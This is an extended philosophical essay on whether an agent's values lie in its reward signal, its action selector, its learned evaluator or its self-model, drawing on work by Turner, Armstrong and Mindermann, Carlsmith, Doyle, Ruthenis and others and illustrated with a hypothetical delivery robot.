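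Training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it needn't favour agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, the goal and red things. Quintin Pope, who worked on these ideas with Turner, makes a similar point about language models in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP. He says developers trained GPT-4 to minimise its errors in predicting text, but insofar as it has goals, minimising those errors isn't one of them unless someone prompts it in a very odd way.

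Turner never claimed that reward-seeking is impossible. In the essay he suggests that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He has since become less confident that AI systems won't seek reward. He had relied on the idea that an agent learns other aims before it learns what reward is, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't make such a model seek reward above all else.

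This argument counts against locating an agent's values in reward. Byrnes reaches much the same conclusion about reward, but places desires in a learned value function. The case for the selector therefore also depends on the fact that a policy-gradient agent may act without an evaluator once training ends. The policy is then the only remaining candidate for what holds the agent's values, apart from the agent's beliefs about itself.

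### Many small influences

Shard theory starts from the idea that if reward strengthens whatever was active when it arrived, an agent trained in many settings should end up with many separate tendencies. *Shard Theory*, a short overview of the research programme, defines shards as computations in a biological or artificial neural network that become active in certain contexts and steer behaviour. When reward follows, the circuits behind a shard become more likely to trigger again on similar inputs. A delivery robot might have one shard that makes it head for open ground when it sees grass and another that makes it head for smooth paving when it carries something fragile. Its values would be the whole collection of shards, which need not be based on a single ranking of outcomes.

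In the AXRP interview, Pope describes two forms that values take: a bias in which plans occur to us, and the ability to compare plans and prefer one to another. As an example of the first form, people asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of a fire crew carrying her out, not an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. The bias can also distort predictions. When people hear about an experiment that punishes groups of beetles for breeding too fast, they tend to expect the beetles to evolve noble restraint, which Pope says is the wrong prediction.

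Some plans occur to us more readily than others, and this bias is good evidence that the choosing part holds values. The bias shapes what we do before any plan is scored, and we could not detect it by examining an evaluator that receives only the plans that did occur to us. But comparing plans is itself evaluation. Shard theory therefore splits up the single utility function without removing evaluation, and it favors the choosing part only where a shard triggers an action directly.

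### Selectors that search

Turner's critics say that plenty of systems do optimise a score. In the online exchange *When is reward ever the optimization target*, one participant points to AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. At each step of its simulated games it takes the move

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(s,a) + u(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $Q$ estimates the chance of winning and $u$ is a bonus for exploring. A language model can work in a similar way if it writes several answers, a learned reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Turner's restriction to model-free policy gradients leaves such systems out. They are also no threat to the argument from explanation, since their evaluators are far from idle, but they do limit how many agents it can tell us about.

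Another criticism in the exchange applies to Turner's own setting. Suppose a machine has two levers and only the left one is good. A simple network that receives no input, trained with REINFORCE, learns to always pull the left lever. If someone swaps the levers after training stops, the network keeps pulling left. The same method can also train a recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, in a setting where swaps sometimes happen. After a swap, this network fails a few times, perhaps five, and then changes levers, although its weights stay the same.

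To see where a number like five could come from, suppose the good lever pays out 80% of the time and the bad one 20%. Each failure is then four times as likely if someone has swapped the levers. If the prior chance of a swap was 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 999 to 1 against. They are still about 4 to 1 against after four failures, but after five they are 1,024 to 999 in favour, and switching levers is the better choice. The recurrent network's behaviour is consistent with this calculation, so a training method that uses no model of the world can produce a policy that contains one.

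The participant compares this with evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. Turner had used evolution to make nearly the opposite point, that selection for genetic fitness did not produce creatures who pursue it. Both are right. A trained agent may not pursue what its training signal rewards, and it may plan even if its training algorithm doesn't.

The lever example is a concrete case of an evaluator inside the selector, but it doesn't show that the recurrent network values reward for its own sake. Turner's test for that is whether an agent would reliably choose reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. The example can't separate the two, because pulling the lever that gives reward is the task.

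The same participant notes that an engineer could replace the recurrent network with one line of code that switches levers after a run of poor results. As long as the levers work as before, the two behave alike. Someone who holds that values are whatever explains behaviour could say that the two have the same values, even though only the network estimates anything. Or they could say that the explanations differ, because only the network would respond to other evidence about the levers. The second answer seems better, because an explanation should cover what an agent would do as well as what it has done.

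Herd, who also takes part in the exchange, expects smarter agents to optimise reward more strictly. He thinks people already do it, but badly. People die for others, and most say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. Herd suggests that the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid, and predicts so much negative reward, that it outweighs everything the machine offers. Turner's simpler account is that these people care about their families. A refusal to enter the machine fits both accounts, and Herd says he isn't sure how anyone would test the question in humans.

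### Tics, slips and unfamiliar situations

If everything the selector produces expresses a value, then someone with a facial tic values twitching, and someone who keeps typing "teh" values the misspelling. The mouse experiments described earlier add to this problem, because they suggest that repetition can strengthen an action regardless of how rewarding it is. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a related worry with Pope. The plans that occur to us include things we have done before and things we find easy, and much of that seems to have little to do with values.

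A defender of the selector can answer that only robust, goal-tracking dispositions count, those that reach the same result by another route when one is blocked. We can test the delivery robot for this by locking the gate to the lawn. If the robot bumps against the gate, or gives up and takes the path, crossing the lawn was a habit. If it looks for a gap in the hedge, it was trying to reach something on the other side of the gate. The tic and the misspelling fail this test. Someone who habitually types "teh", for example, won't look for another way to produce it when the *h* key is broken.

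The same reply helps answer the objection that a selector can't represent its own errors. Although nothing in a policy marks an action as wrong, a robot that drifts off course and steers back treats the drift as an error in practice. But this standard identifies only failures to reach the goal, so it can't be used to show that the goal itself was a mistake, which is what the evaluator's defenders wanted to say about the lawn.

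Situations the agent has never met are harder to account for. A policy that is a finite list has no entry for a fallen tree. A neural network will produce some action for any input, so its dispositions are definite even where nobody has observed them, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But the network's response to the tree may be an accident of its weights, and it seems wrong to call that a value. The evaluator has no advantage here, because its scores for unfamiliar cases are also extrapolations, as in the counterfeit notes example.

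In principle, an agent can track a goal without an evaluator. A list with the entries "if left of the route, steer right" and "if right of the route, steer left" will correct a robot's course without comparing anything with a target. But such lists soon become impractical. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a situation, a complete list needs 1,048,576 entries, while a routine that compares predicted positions with a destination can cover them all. An agent that finds its way round obstacles it has never seen probably contains something that ranks results, which is an evaluator by the definition used here.

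In the AXRP interview, Pope tells Filan that values differ from the rest of our planning partly because of social approval and partly because we endorse them. A programmer who is better at Python than JavaScript might happily take a pill that made JavaScript their stronger language, but would want to remain a good person. This kind of endorsement ranks possible future selves. It could be one more disposition, to take some pills and refuse others, but it functions as an evaluator of the agent itself.

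So the selector's defenders can exclude tics and slips, but usually only by counting some evaluation as part of the selector. They can still insist that the evaluation must affect what the agent does, which rules out a critic that no choice depends on. The delivery robot's behavior at the locked gate therefore matters a great deal. If it gives up on the lawn, rewriting its selector to follow the scores removes only a habit. If it searches for the gap in the hedge, the same rewrite removes something it was pursuing, even though its critic scores the lawn at only 4.

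## Whether there is a fact about which part holds the values

To infer an agent's values from its behaviour, we have to assume something about how well it turns those values into actions. If the delivery robot meets a locked gate and gives up on reaching the lawn, it might not care about the lawn, or it might care a great deal and be bad at finding gaps in hedges.

### Many splits of one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who wants to work out what a person values. They give this observer every advantage: it already knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$. The observer tries to explain the policy with two things. A reward function $R$ scores each action in each situation, and here it stands for what the person wants, not for a training signal. A planner $p$ is a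 rule that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill and bias. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

They prove that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that reward function. One such planner outputs $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So any behaviour is compatible with any values if we can assume any kind of irrationality. Further observation can't show which values the agent has, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

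Three of the compatible pairs are so easy to construct that Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

- The fully rational pair uses a reward function $R_\pi$ that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the highest-scoring action.
- The indifferent pair scores everything 0, and its planner simply follows the policy.
- The anti-rational pair uses $-R_\pi$, with a planner that takes the lowest-scoring action.

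Reversing both the planner and the reward function in any other pair $(p, R)$ also leaves the behaviour unchanged. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$.

The theorem covers policies without randomness, so suppose the delivery robot draws a number from 1 to 10 before each trip, and that this number counts as part of its situation. The robot takes the path only when it draws a 10. Rewrite A makes it take the path every time. Each split below gives an average score per trip for the robot's present behaviour and for its behaviour after that rewrite.

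| Split | What the robot wants | How it plans | Now | After A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Path 10, lawn 4 | Takes the lower-scoring route nine times in ten | 4.6 | 10 |
| Intended, reversed | Path −10, lawn −4 | Takes the higher-scoring route nine times in ten | −4.6 | −10 |
| Fully rational | 1 for the route it now takes on each number, 0 for the other | Takes the higher-scoring route | 1 | 0.1 |
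| Indifferent | 0 for both routes | Follows its policy | 0 | 0 |
| Anti-rational | −1 for the route it now takes on each number, 0 for the other | Takes the lower-scoring route | −1 | −0.1 |

All five splits predict the same trips, but rewrite A is an improvement under two of them, a loss under two, and makes no difference under the fifth. Even the reversed split is not a strange reading, since an economist might look at the robot's choices and conclude that it prefers the lawn and occasionally slips.

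### Why simplicity doesn't pick the intended split

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong writes in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* that he initially thought this might help here too. He and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Their argument goes as follows:

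1. A program that produces a compatible pair needs only one short extra step, applying $p$ to $R$, to produce the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Each degenerate pair takes only a few short steps to build from the policy. So these pairs are close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs. So the intended pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

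This result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the intended pair is the single symbol "0". Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express the basic steps briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the intended pair. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't either, because one can use the indifferent pair in some situations and the fully rational pair in the rest.

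They also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because a reasonable account of someone's values has to specify all their biases, including why an irrelevant number seems to sway what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is the weakest part of the case, because the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if the behaviour really does come from wants and a flawed planner. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since each would contain the intended pair plus a little extra code. The reasoning also seems to prove too much. A physicist could write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and have laws that do nothing, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

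The reversed pair is harder to dismiss. Two cancelling minus signs in a physical theory do no harm, because the predictions stay the same. But an assistant that took $-R$ to be what a person wants would always work against them. A preference for shorter programs might still favour $R$ by a few symbols, but that is a weak basis for protecting a person's interests, and the margin could change with the programming language.

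### Reading the code

The theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour, but we could open the delivery robot and read its program. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes two versions of an old philosophical project that differ in this way. Donald Davidson wanted to work out a person's beliefs and desires from their behaviour, whereas David Lewis allowed the interpreter all the physical facts about the person.

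Knowing how an agent's program reaches a decision helps show what the agent wants. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want money and be going by the cards, or she may want Bob to win, so that she can flatter and seduce him, and be going by his confidence. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below half, she seems to want Bob to win.

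This works only if we know what the parts of her program mean. Someone who found the variables without their names would have to establish that one of them stands for the chance of winning rather than the chance of losing. The robot's score table has the same problem. The numbers 10 and 4 could measure benefits, or they could measure something to avoid, such as wear on the wheels, in which case the robot mostly makes the better choice. We can check by looking at how else the program uses the numbers. If the selector was trained on them, and training made higher-scoring routes more likely, they function as benefits.

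It takes a further step to get from "this component scores routes" to "this component holds the robot's values". *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* (Armstrong, 2018) examines this step with a toy model of anchoring, in which a random number gets a quarter of the weight in what someone will pay for an object. The rest of the price comes from three subroutines, for how much the person needs the object, how they feel on seeing it, and what similar objects are like. If the random number enters the estimate of need, its effect looks like an error, since it has no bearing on need. If it affects the feelings, perhaps the person enjoys naming prices close to numbers they have just heard, and the effect is a preference.

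The wiring makes one label more natural, but Armstrong holds that the original result still applies, with whole algorithms in place of planners. Counting irrelevant inputs as errors is an extra assumption, though a small one. A commenter doubted that internal differences matter unless they show up in behaviour somewhere. Armstrong agreed that one could detect them in programs as clean as these, but thought it would be much harder in messier ones. So by inspecting the robot, we can learn that it contains two mechanisms, what each responds to and how they interact. Once we know this, no further fact about the wiring would settle which mechanism is "values" and which is "bias".

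### What could settle the label

One reply is that causal role settles the question, an approach philosophers call functionalism. On this view, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs in the right way to produce action, so the component that does this is the desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism doesn't determine whether an AI system has desires until someone specifies the role. A loose role is easy to fill. Chalmers, for example, thinks even a thermostat plausibly has a goal in a generalised sense. In the delivery robot, the selector fills the role "produces its actions", while the evaluator fills the role "supplies the standard for correcting its actions". The reply therefore assumes that one role is the right one for values. It would look much stronger if several independently plausible roles picked out the same component in most agents.

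Another reply is that a component's function in training might tell us what it is for, just as a heart is for pumping blood because hearts were selected for pumping. If the robot's scores existed to steer its selector, a selector that ignores them is malfunctioning. This assumes that the purpose of the training is also the agent's purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar argument about people, because it would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. Pope denies that a language model aims to minimise its training errors, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adds that this goal is so abstract that we wouldn't necessarily expect it to be a psychological one. Another problem is that if an engineer typed in the robot's final program by hand, the copy would have no training history and so, on this view, none of the original's values,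 though it would do everything the original does.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose stating the needed assumptions openly. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what it is reasonable to want and how it is reasonable to pursue it. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about who is being irrational. A sequel to *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* proposes relying on the agent's own model of which of its tendencies are biases.

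How much we can infer about an agent's values from its behavior depends on what we assume about the agent. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that if we know only that a learner's regret becomes negligible over time, we can infer its preferred action in each situation but nothing general about how it ranks the others. If we assume instead that it chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability, we can bound the error in our estimate of its whole reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant, given a model of how it plans. We can also use what we know about an agent's values to infer its beliefs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) considers an agent choosing between two treatments when a hidden variable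 determines which one works. By changing the odds of that variable and noting when the agent switches, we can learn how effective it thinks the treatments are, but only if we already know it wants to cure the patient.

These results show how to infer values from assumptions, but they don't establish which assumptions to make. This would be a serious problem if small, equally reasonable changes to the assumptions reversed the conclusion, and studies of human judgement give some reason to worry that they could. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. In the discussion under the sequel, Armstrong says that whether some drives are values or biases is "fundamentally indeterminate in principle", though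 good judgements are possible in practice.

### Values that no single part contains

There may be no single component that holds the agent's values, although the replies so far are attempts to identify one. In *Ah Motiva 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) suggests that a value may be "diasystemic", meaning that it runs across the whole mind and consists of everything else in it.

His main example is friendship. Someone who values a friend notices that friend in a crowd more readily than an acquaintance, and has skills and habits that require the friend's company. If the two drift apart, these patterns can bring them back together. If someone deleted all of the person's memories and habits connected with the friend and left only a feeling of warmth, the warmth might quickly fade, because nothing would draw the person back into the friendship.

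Reaching for blueberries is a simpler case. It seems odd to say that a liking for blueberries is partly in the hands, since the hands only carry out what deeper circuits decide. Benson-Tilsen replies that people have to know what blueberries are to like them, and they learn this by interacting with the berries. Different hands would have done as well, but something had to make that interaction possible.

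This shows that valuing blueberries depends on being able to recognize them. But something a value depends on may not be part of that value, just as a power station isn't part of the lamps that depend on it. The dependence still matters for an agent that rewrites itself. If the delivery robot keeps its score table but replaces its vision system with one that classifies flower beds as paved path, it will head for the flower beds even though its scores haven't changed.

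Benson-Tilsen's claim is stronger for people than for minds in general. He allows that a more cleanly designed mind might keep its values separate, and he thinks some values aren't diasystemic even in us. The desire to have a parliament make decisions, for example, can govern many parts of a mind without being made of them. But if such a value can't control the mind's new ways of thinking, whatever does control them will displace it.

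One test of the idea would be to transplant one component into an agent with different senses and skills. If the recipient then pursued the same things as the original agent in unfamiliar situations, that would be strong evidence that the component held the value. If the transplant worked only when most of the original agent was moved too, that would support Benson-Tilsen's view.

### Choosing what counts

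The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches the problem through metaethics, the study of what value is. He examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealised version of you, perhaps better informed or more consistent, would value. He compares people with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. We could read Clippy's values from the slot and make Clippy cleverer without changing the slot. Carlsmith assumes that humans have no such slot. Our desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so the idealisation has to produce our values, and we can't check its output against values we already have.

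That makes the choice of procedure crucial, and Carlsmith doubts that anything settles it. A version of him with full information, which seems a natural requirement, might need a brain the size of a galaxy. It might urge him to fill the world with patterns of light that he can't understand, when he would rather create happy puppies. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

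Using our present attitudes to choose the procedure doesn't settle the matter either, because those attitudes conflict too. Someone might want a colleague to suffer and also want to be rid of that desire. Most of us would side with the second desire, but Carlsmith asks why being about another desire should give it more authority. Using our idealised attitudes instead is circular, because they are produced by the procedure we are trying to choose. For example, a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

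Carlsmith concludes that at some point we have to choose what to treat as authoritative. He treats facts about what we would want under various conditions as advice that we can accept or reject. A friend of his was distressed that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend can reject that self. This doesn't make every choice equally good, since someone who already values something can still be mistaken about how to get it. He also doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could.

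If almost every sensible way of reflecting led to the same values, there would be much more to discover and less to choose, although Carlsmith thinks one could reject even that result. He admits that choices about what to value feel as though they could be terrible mistakes, which is puzzling if those choices create the standard they are judged by. He also has no worked-out account of how they differ from arbitrary choices. He notes only that we care which option we take, whereas we would be indifferent between two identical bales of hay.

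The delivery robot has no neutral standpoint from which to make this choice, just as it had none for ranking the three rewrites. It also differs from both of Carlsmith's examples, because it has a table of scores that anyone can read, which a person lacks, and it mostly acts against those scores, which Clippy does not.

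## The agent's own account of its goals as a third candidate

An agent that can inspect itself will usually form beliefs about what it is trying to do. These beliefs are part of its self-model, its representation of itself. The delivery robot could read its score table and conclude that it prefers the paved path. It could instead read its travel log, find that it crossed the lawn on 900 of its last 1,000 trips, and conclude that it prefers grass. Or it could read its own sales brochure, which describes a robot that always takes the fastest route, and believe that description. The belief from the brochure matches neither the selector nor the evaluator, but it could still shape the robot's successor, because an agent has to plan a rewrite from what it believes about itself.

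### A program that decides by describing itself

In his doctoral thesis, *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), Jon Doyle designed a program called SEAN that decides by consulting descriptions of itself. SEAN represents its beliefs, desires, intentions, skills and values as statements in a single language that includes a name for the program, so it can reason about its own desires in the same terms as anything else. It records each inference as a reason for the conclusion. It holds a belief or desire only while at least one such reason stands, and it can cancel a reason by finding another reason against it.

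SEAN's values are statements called policies, which suggest options during a decision and supply reasons for or against them. In Doyle's illustration, a robot, Robbie, is opening a door when a woman approaches. Chivalry is a reason to hold the door for her. Robbie then reflects that a modern woman may find chivalry insulting, which cancels that reason, and holds the door out of ordinary politeness instead. Policies rank one sort of reason above another in certain circumstances rather than adding up scores, so the program faces a dilemma if no policy ranks the reasons it has.

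Doyle wanted his program, SEAN, to be able to change any part of itself, built-in or not, by deliberating about the change. He also wanted it to start with values that would keep it from lightly changing itself out of existence. When SEAN considers altering a policy, it consults other policies, and all of them are statements it holds about itself.

Doyle left much of the design unfinished, and he was unsure whether these statements are SEAN's desires or only its beliefs about its desires. In the thesis he treats them as beliefs. People sometimes infer a desire from their own behaviour, as when someone who didn't think they were hungry sees how much they have eaten and decides they must have been. That inference could be wrong, and a mistaken belief that one wants food is not a desire for food. The belief rests on other beliefs about what one did, while a desire usually rests partly on other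 desires. Doyle guesses that he should have treated the statements as the desires themselves.

Even then, SEAN could be wrong about itself. It has direct access to its list of desires, but it may not understand the procedures it uses to read the list and act on it. Doyle imagines running the program on a computer that displays its entire state in a bank of lights. Someone who watched the lights and understood the computer's design could know at least as much about SEAN as SEAN could.

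### Leaving the bias out

A self-model might help to separate a value from a bias. Suppose the agent in Armstrong's anchoring example would pay 40 for an object without seeing a random number, and the number it sees is 80. The number gets a quarter of the weight, so the agent pays 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 = 50. In the sequel to *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, Armstrong lets the agent predict its own later choices. The agent leaves the number out of its prediction, so it expects to pay 40. This forecast is 10 too low, but Armstrong suggests that it could still correctly describe what the agent values, in which case the extra 10 is a mistake.

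This is weak evidence by itself, because people's self-models can leave out things they care about. Someone who expects not to regret missing a cousin's wedding, but then cries all afternoon, has probably learned that the cousin mattered to them.

In Armstrong's next, stronger version, the agent can act before the sale to block its later self from seeing the number. It does so whenever it knows that the number would affect the price, and only then. This resembles what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a higher-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. Armstrong then proposes to define an agent's reward as the reward it models itself as having. This definition adds the kind of assumption that he and Mindermann had shown to be necessary, since behaviour alone is consistent with any values.

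The blocking is persuasive partly because we already think a random number has no bearing on an object's worth. Someone might also cross the street to avoid a charity collector, knowing that they would give face to face. This blocks an influence on their later self too, but it is far from clear that their generosity is the bias. Under Armstrong's definition, whether it is depends on whether they see themselves as too easily persuaded to give or as avoiding their own conscience.

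A person might change their mind about what they really want. A commenter on Armstrong's sequel describes a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether they really want it, although the experience of taking it stays the same. Introspection, an argument or a brain scan could each change the philosopher's view, and they might never know when they had finished changing it. Armstrong agreed that this is one of the major problems for his proposal.

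### Working out what the habits were for

In *Value Formation*, Thane Ruthenis describes how an agent could come to have explicit goals. The model assumes that a blind and greedy process, such as evolution or the usual methods for training neural networks, shapes the agent. A greedy process makes only changes that immediately improve performance a little.

At first, the agent has only heuristics, which are tendencies to take particular actions when it detects certain things. Together they earn it perhaps half the available reward. The process kept these heuristics because they worked, so they contain knowledge, but the agent can't state that knowledge or use it in a plan.

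When the environment becomes too complex for fixed heuristics, the process adds a general planner, which can pursue any target. Ruthenis thinks a greedy process usually won't make reward that target. The agent may have no concept of what it is being selected for, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. And a planner that ignored the heuristics would lose everything they encode, so the agent would get worse before it got better.

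The heuristics supply the planner's first targets. The planner works out how they operate by recording when each one triggers and what follows, and by trying them out on imagined situations. In a discussion of the model, Ruthenis gives the example of someone resting in an unfamiliar forest at night who hears crunching sounds and is suddenly on guard without knowing why. Afterwards they can turn the reaction into a rule about such sounds, ask what the rule is for, and conclude that they don't want a predator to surprise them. Once they have stated that goal, they can camp away from noisy waterfalls or teach a child what to listen for. The original reaction couldn't have led them to do either, because it occurred only when they heard the sounds.

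In the next step, which Ruthenis calls value compilation, the planner looks for a more general purpose behind the stated goals. If two goals together keep some third thing steady, the planner guesses that this was their purpose and pursues it directly instead of the original two. For example, a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he values signs of high status. He would then happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child. If two goals conflict and have no common purpose, the planner trades them off according to how strongly the heuristics behind them respond.

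A person's account of what they like depends on the order of their experiences. Someone who lives where spiders are rare, and enjoys pictures of them and articles about their biology, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move somewhere full of spiders and discover that they are terrified, they may decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear. If they had lived among spiders all along, they might have concluded only that spiders are interesting but unnerving.

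A planner can also misjudge what a heuristic was for. Some heuristics interfere with the process, for instance by blocking any line of thought that ends in hating one's friends. People also take shortcuts by adopting a ready-made account of their values from a religion or ideology. Ruthenis accepts that the final values may have little to do with the heuristics the agent started with.

The delivery robot's habit of crossing the lawn shows how much the planner has to guess. If the robot learned the habit while the path was closed, its planner could infer that the goal was to take whatever route is open, and switch to the path once it reopens. It could also infer that the goal was to be on grass, and look for more grass. Both guesses fit the travel log. The planner could test the habit on an imagined lawn full of holes, but if the robot has never encountered one, its response may be accidental.

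The model's most doubtful step is the one where the planner takes control from the heuristics. A commenter on *Value Formation* sees no reason why this should happen, and suspects that more general heuristics would keep directing the planner. Ruthenis replies that an agent with a single overall goal could rebuild whatever heuristics it needed in a new environment, so training would tend towards such an agent. This suggests such an agent would perform well, but training might never produce one. Ruthenis is also unsure whether every heuristic should count as a candidate value. On balance, he thinks even a knack for folding blankets should, though it would be too weak to affect the result much.

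### Can a goal stored as a belief steer the agent?

An agent's account of its goals affects what it does only if something makes the agent act on it. Byrnes and Towards Keeperhood argued about this online. Both were considering an agent whose world-model proposes thoughts and plans and whose learned value function scores them. Byrnes thinks that what the value function has learned ultimately determines what such an agent pursues. Towards Keeperhood thinks that in a very reflective agent, goals stored as beliefs could come to determine what it pursues instead.

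Towards Keeperhood first argues that thoughtful people's views about what they should do are often more consistent than their feelings, because abstract arguments change beliefs more easily than they change feelings. If acting on the self-model keeps bringing more reward than expected, learning will raise the scores of whatever the self-model recommends. The agent could then pursue the self-model's goals in situations unlike those it learned from, even if the value function would not otherwise have favoured those goals.

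Byrnes replies that an apparent conflict between self-model and value function is a conflict between two thoughts. The idea of yourself lying in bed is a different thought from the feel of the pillow, and the same value function can score them differently. He grants that people's thoughts about themselves tend to be more consistent, because hard thinking brings such thoughts to mind and is also how people reduce conflicts between their desires. Someone might develop a habit of thinking about themselves before they act. But they would do so only where it had led to good results, and the habit's effect on their behaviour would still depend on how those thoughts scored.

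Towards Keeperhood then put more weight on the simplicity of the value function. The value function can't evaluate an abstract argument, so it relies on rules of thumb, such as lowering a plan's score when the agent thinks "this is bad for accomplishing my goals". In an exceptionally capable thinker, the value function might learn to copy an explicit estimate of expected utility from the world-model. It would technically still decide what the agent does, but goals stored as beliefs would determine the scores.

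An agent could reach this point gradually. It asks what its goals are, and the plans it makes with an answer in mind score better than those it makes without one, so asking the question comes to score well. Carefully checking whether a plan would achieve the stated goals comes to score well for the same reason. If the world-model's predictions are repeatedly better than the value function's first estimates, learning adjusts the estimates to match the predictions.

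Byrnes agrees that the value function is simple. He thinks of it as roughly a big table that assigns a positive or negative value to each concept in a thought and adds up the values. For example, the thought of getting up to eat some candy scores higher because of the candy and lower because of having to stand up when tired. He suspects that Towards Keeperhood goes wrong by treating the components as intelligent agents instead of parts of a larger machine. Learning changes the entries in a table, but the table can't trust a self-model or be fooled by one.

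He also argues that the two components do different jobs. Suppose you plan to pick the lock on a cabinet and eat the candy inside. The world-model predicts whether you will succeed, and the more confidently it predicts success, the more active the concept of eating candy becomes in your thought. The value function only needs to give that concept a positive weight. Towards Keeperhood accepted this and conceded that it had been confused in treating the value function as predicting whether plans would work.

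The disagreement then moved to large and distant goals. Towards Keeperhood points out that the value function doesn't score saving 1,000 lives 1,000 times as high as saving one. Suppose it gives 5 to saving one life and 8 to saving 1,000, and the agent can either save one person for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000. Weighted by probability, the scores are 5 and 0.8, which favours the certain rescue, but the expected numbers of lives saved are 1 and 100, which favours the gamble. Towards Keeperhood thinks that for very reflective people, explicit estimates like the expected number of lives saved determine which difficult long-term goals they achieve.

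Byrnes doubts that people work towards distant goals because of such estimates. He thinks the work usually feels good already, because people they admire would approve of it. For example, someone saving for a car can be proud of saving long before they buy it. Towards Keeperhood agreed that this is probably how human motivation works, but thought the main point still held. Wanting approval may explain why someone compares two plans, but not why they choose one over the other.

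According to Byrnes, a goal needs some connection to reward before it can motivate anyone. If he declared that his utility was, by definition, the fraction of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, he would feel no urge to increase it. He adds that reward keeps correcting the value function. Towards Keeperhood had imagined someone trained to find productive thinking rewarding, who could then apply it to almost any goal. Byrnes objects that this assumes learning stops when training does. If a woman with depression puts on the jazz she has always loved and gets nothing from it, she turns it off and learns not to bother when she is in that mood. Similarly, a goal that stops leading to reward should lose its appeal. Towards Keeperhood accepted this objection.

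By the end, both agreed that an agent acts on a thought only if the thought scores well, and that the world-model works out which plan serves a goal. They still disagree about how much the value function determines which goal the agent pursues. Towards Keeperhood thinks the high score may belong to a thought such as "I am thinking like the person I want to be", in which case the goal could have been different without changing the score. Towards Keeperhood also thinks there are many ways to extend a value function's scores to new cases. Humans may do this in similar ways because their brains are similar, while an AI with a different design might do it very differently.

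Byrnes holds that the goal itself has to score well, through its links to things like pain, friendship, curiosity or social approval. But he allows that approval can support many different goals, because cultural norms are somewhat arbitrary, which brings his view considerably closer to Towards Keeperhood's. He also thinks that merely imagining an admired person's approval can be rewarding. Towards Keeperhood found this odd but plausible, since it might explain how people pick up values from fictional characters.

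As with ideals like freedom, the correction may come too slowly to matter if a goal's results lie 200 years away, and it never comes if the agent is an AI system that has stopped learning. In either case, a goal the agent only believes it has could steer it for a long time.

### Values as something to find out

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think people don't know their own values and have to learn about them. People often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, which sounds like the correction of a false belief. Wentworth and Lorell propose that reward is the evidence for such corrections.

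In their example, you taste escamoles for the first time and enjoy them, so you raise your estimate of how much you value them. Then someone tells you they are ant larvae, and you feel disgusted and lower the estimate. Someone else tells you they are very healthy. You already believe that you value health, so you raise the estimate again without any new feeling. Finally, you reflect that any insect in your mouth would disgust you, so the disgust is weak evidence about your values, and you undo part of the reduction it caused.

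Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose it rains on 30% of nights, a sprinkler runs on half of them regardless of the weather, and either will wet the pavement. If you find the pavement wet in the morning, the probability that it rained is

$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{0.3}{1 - 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.46.$$

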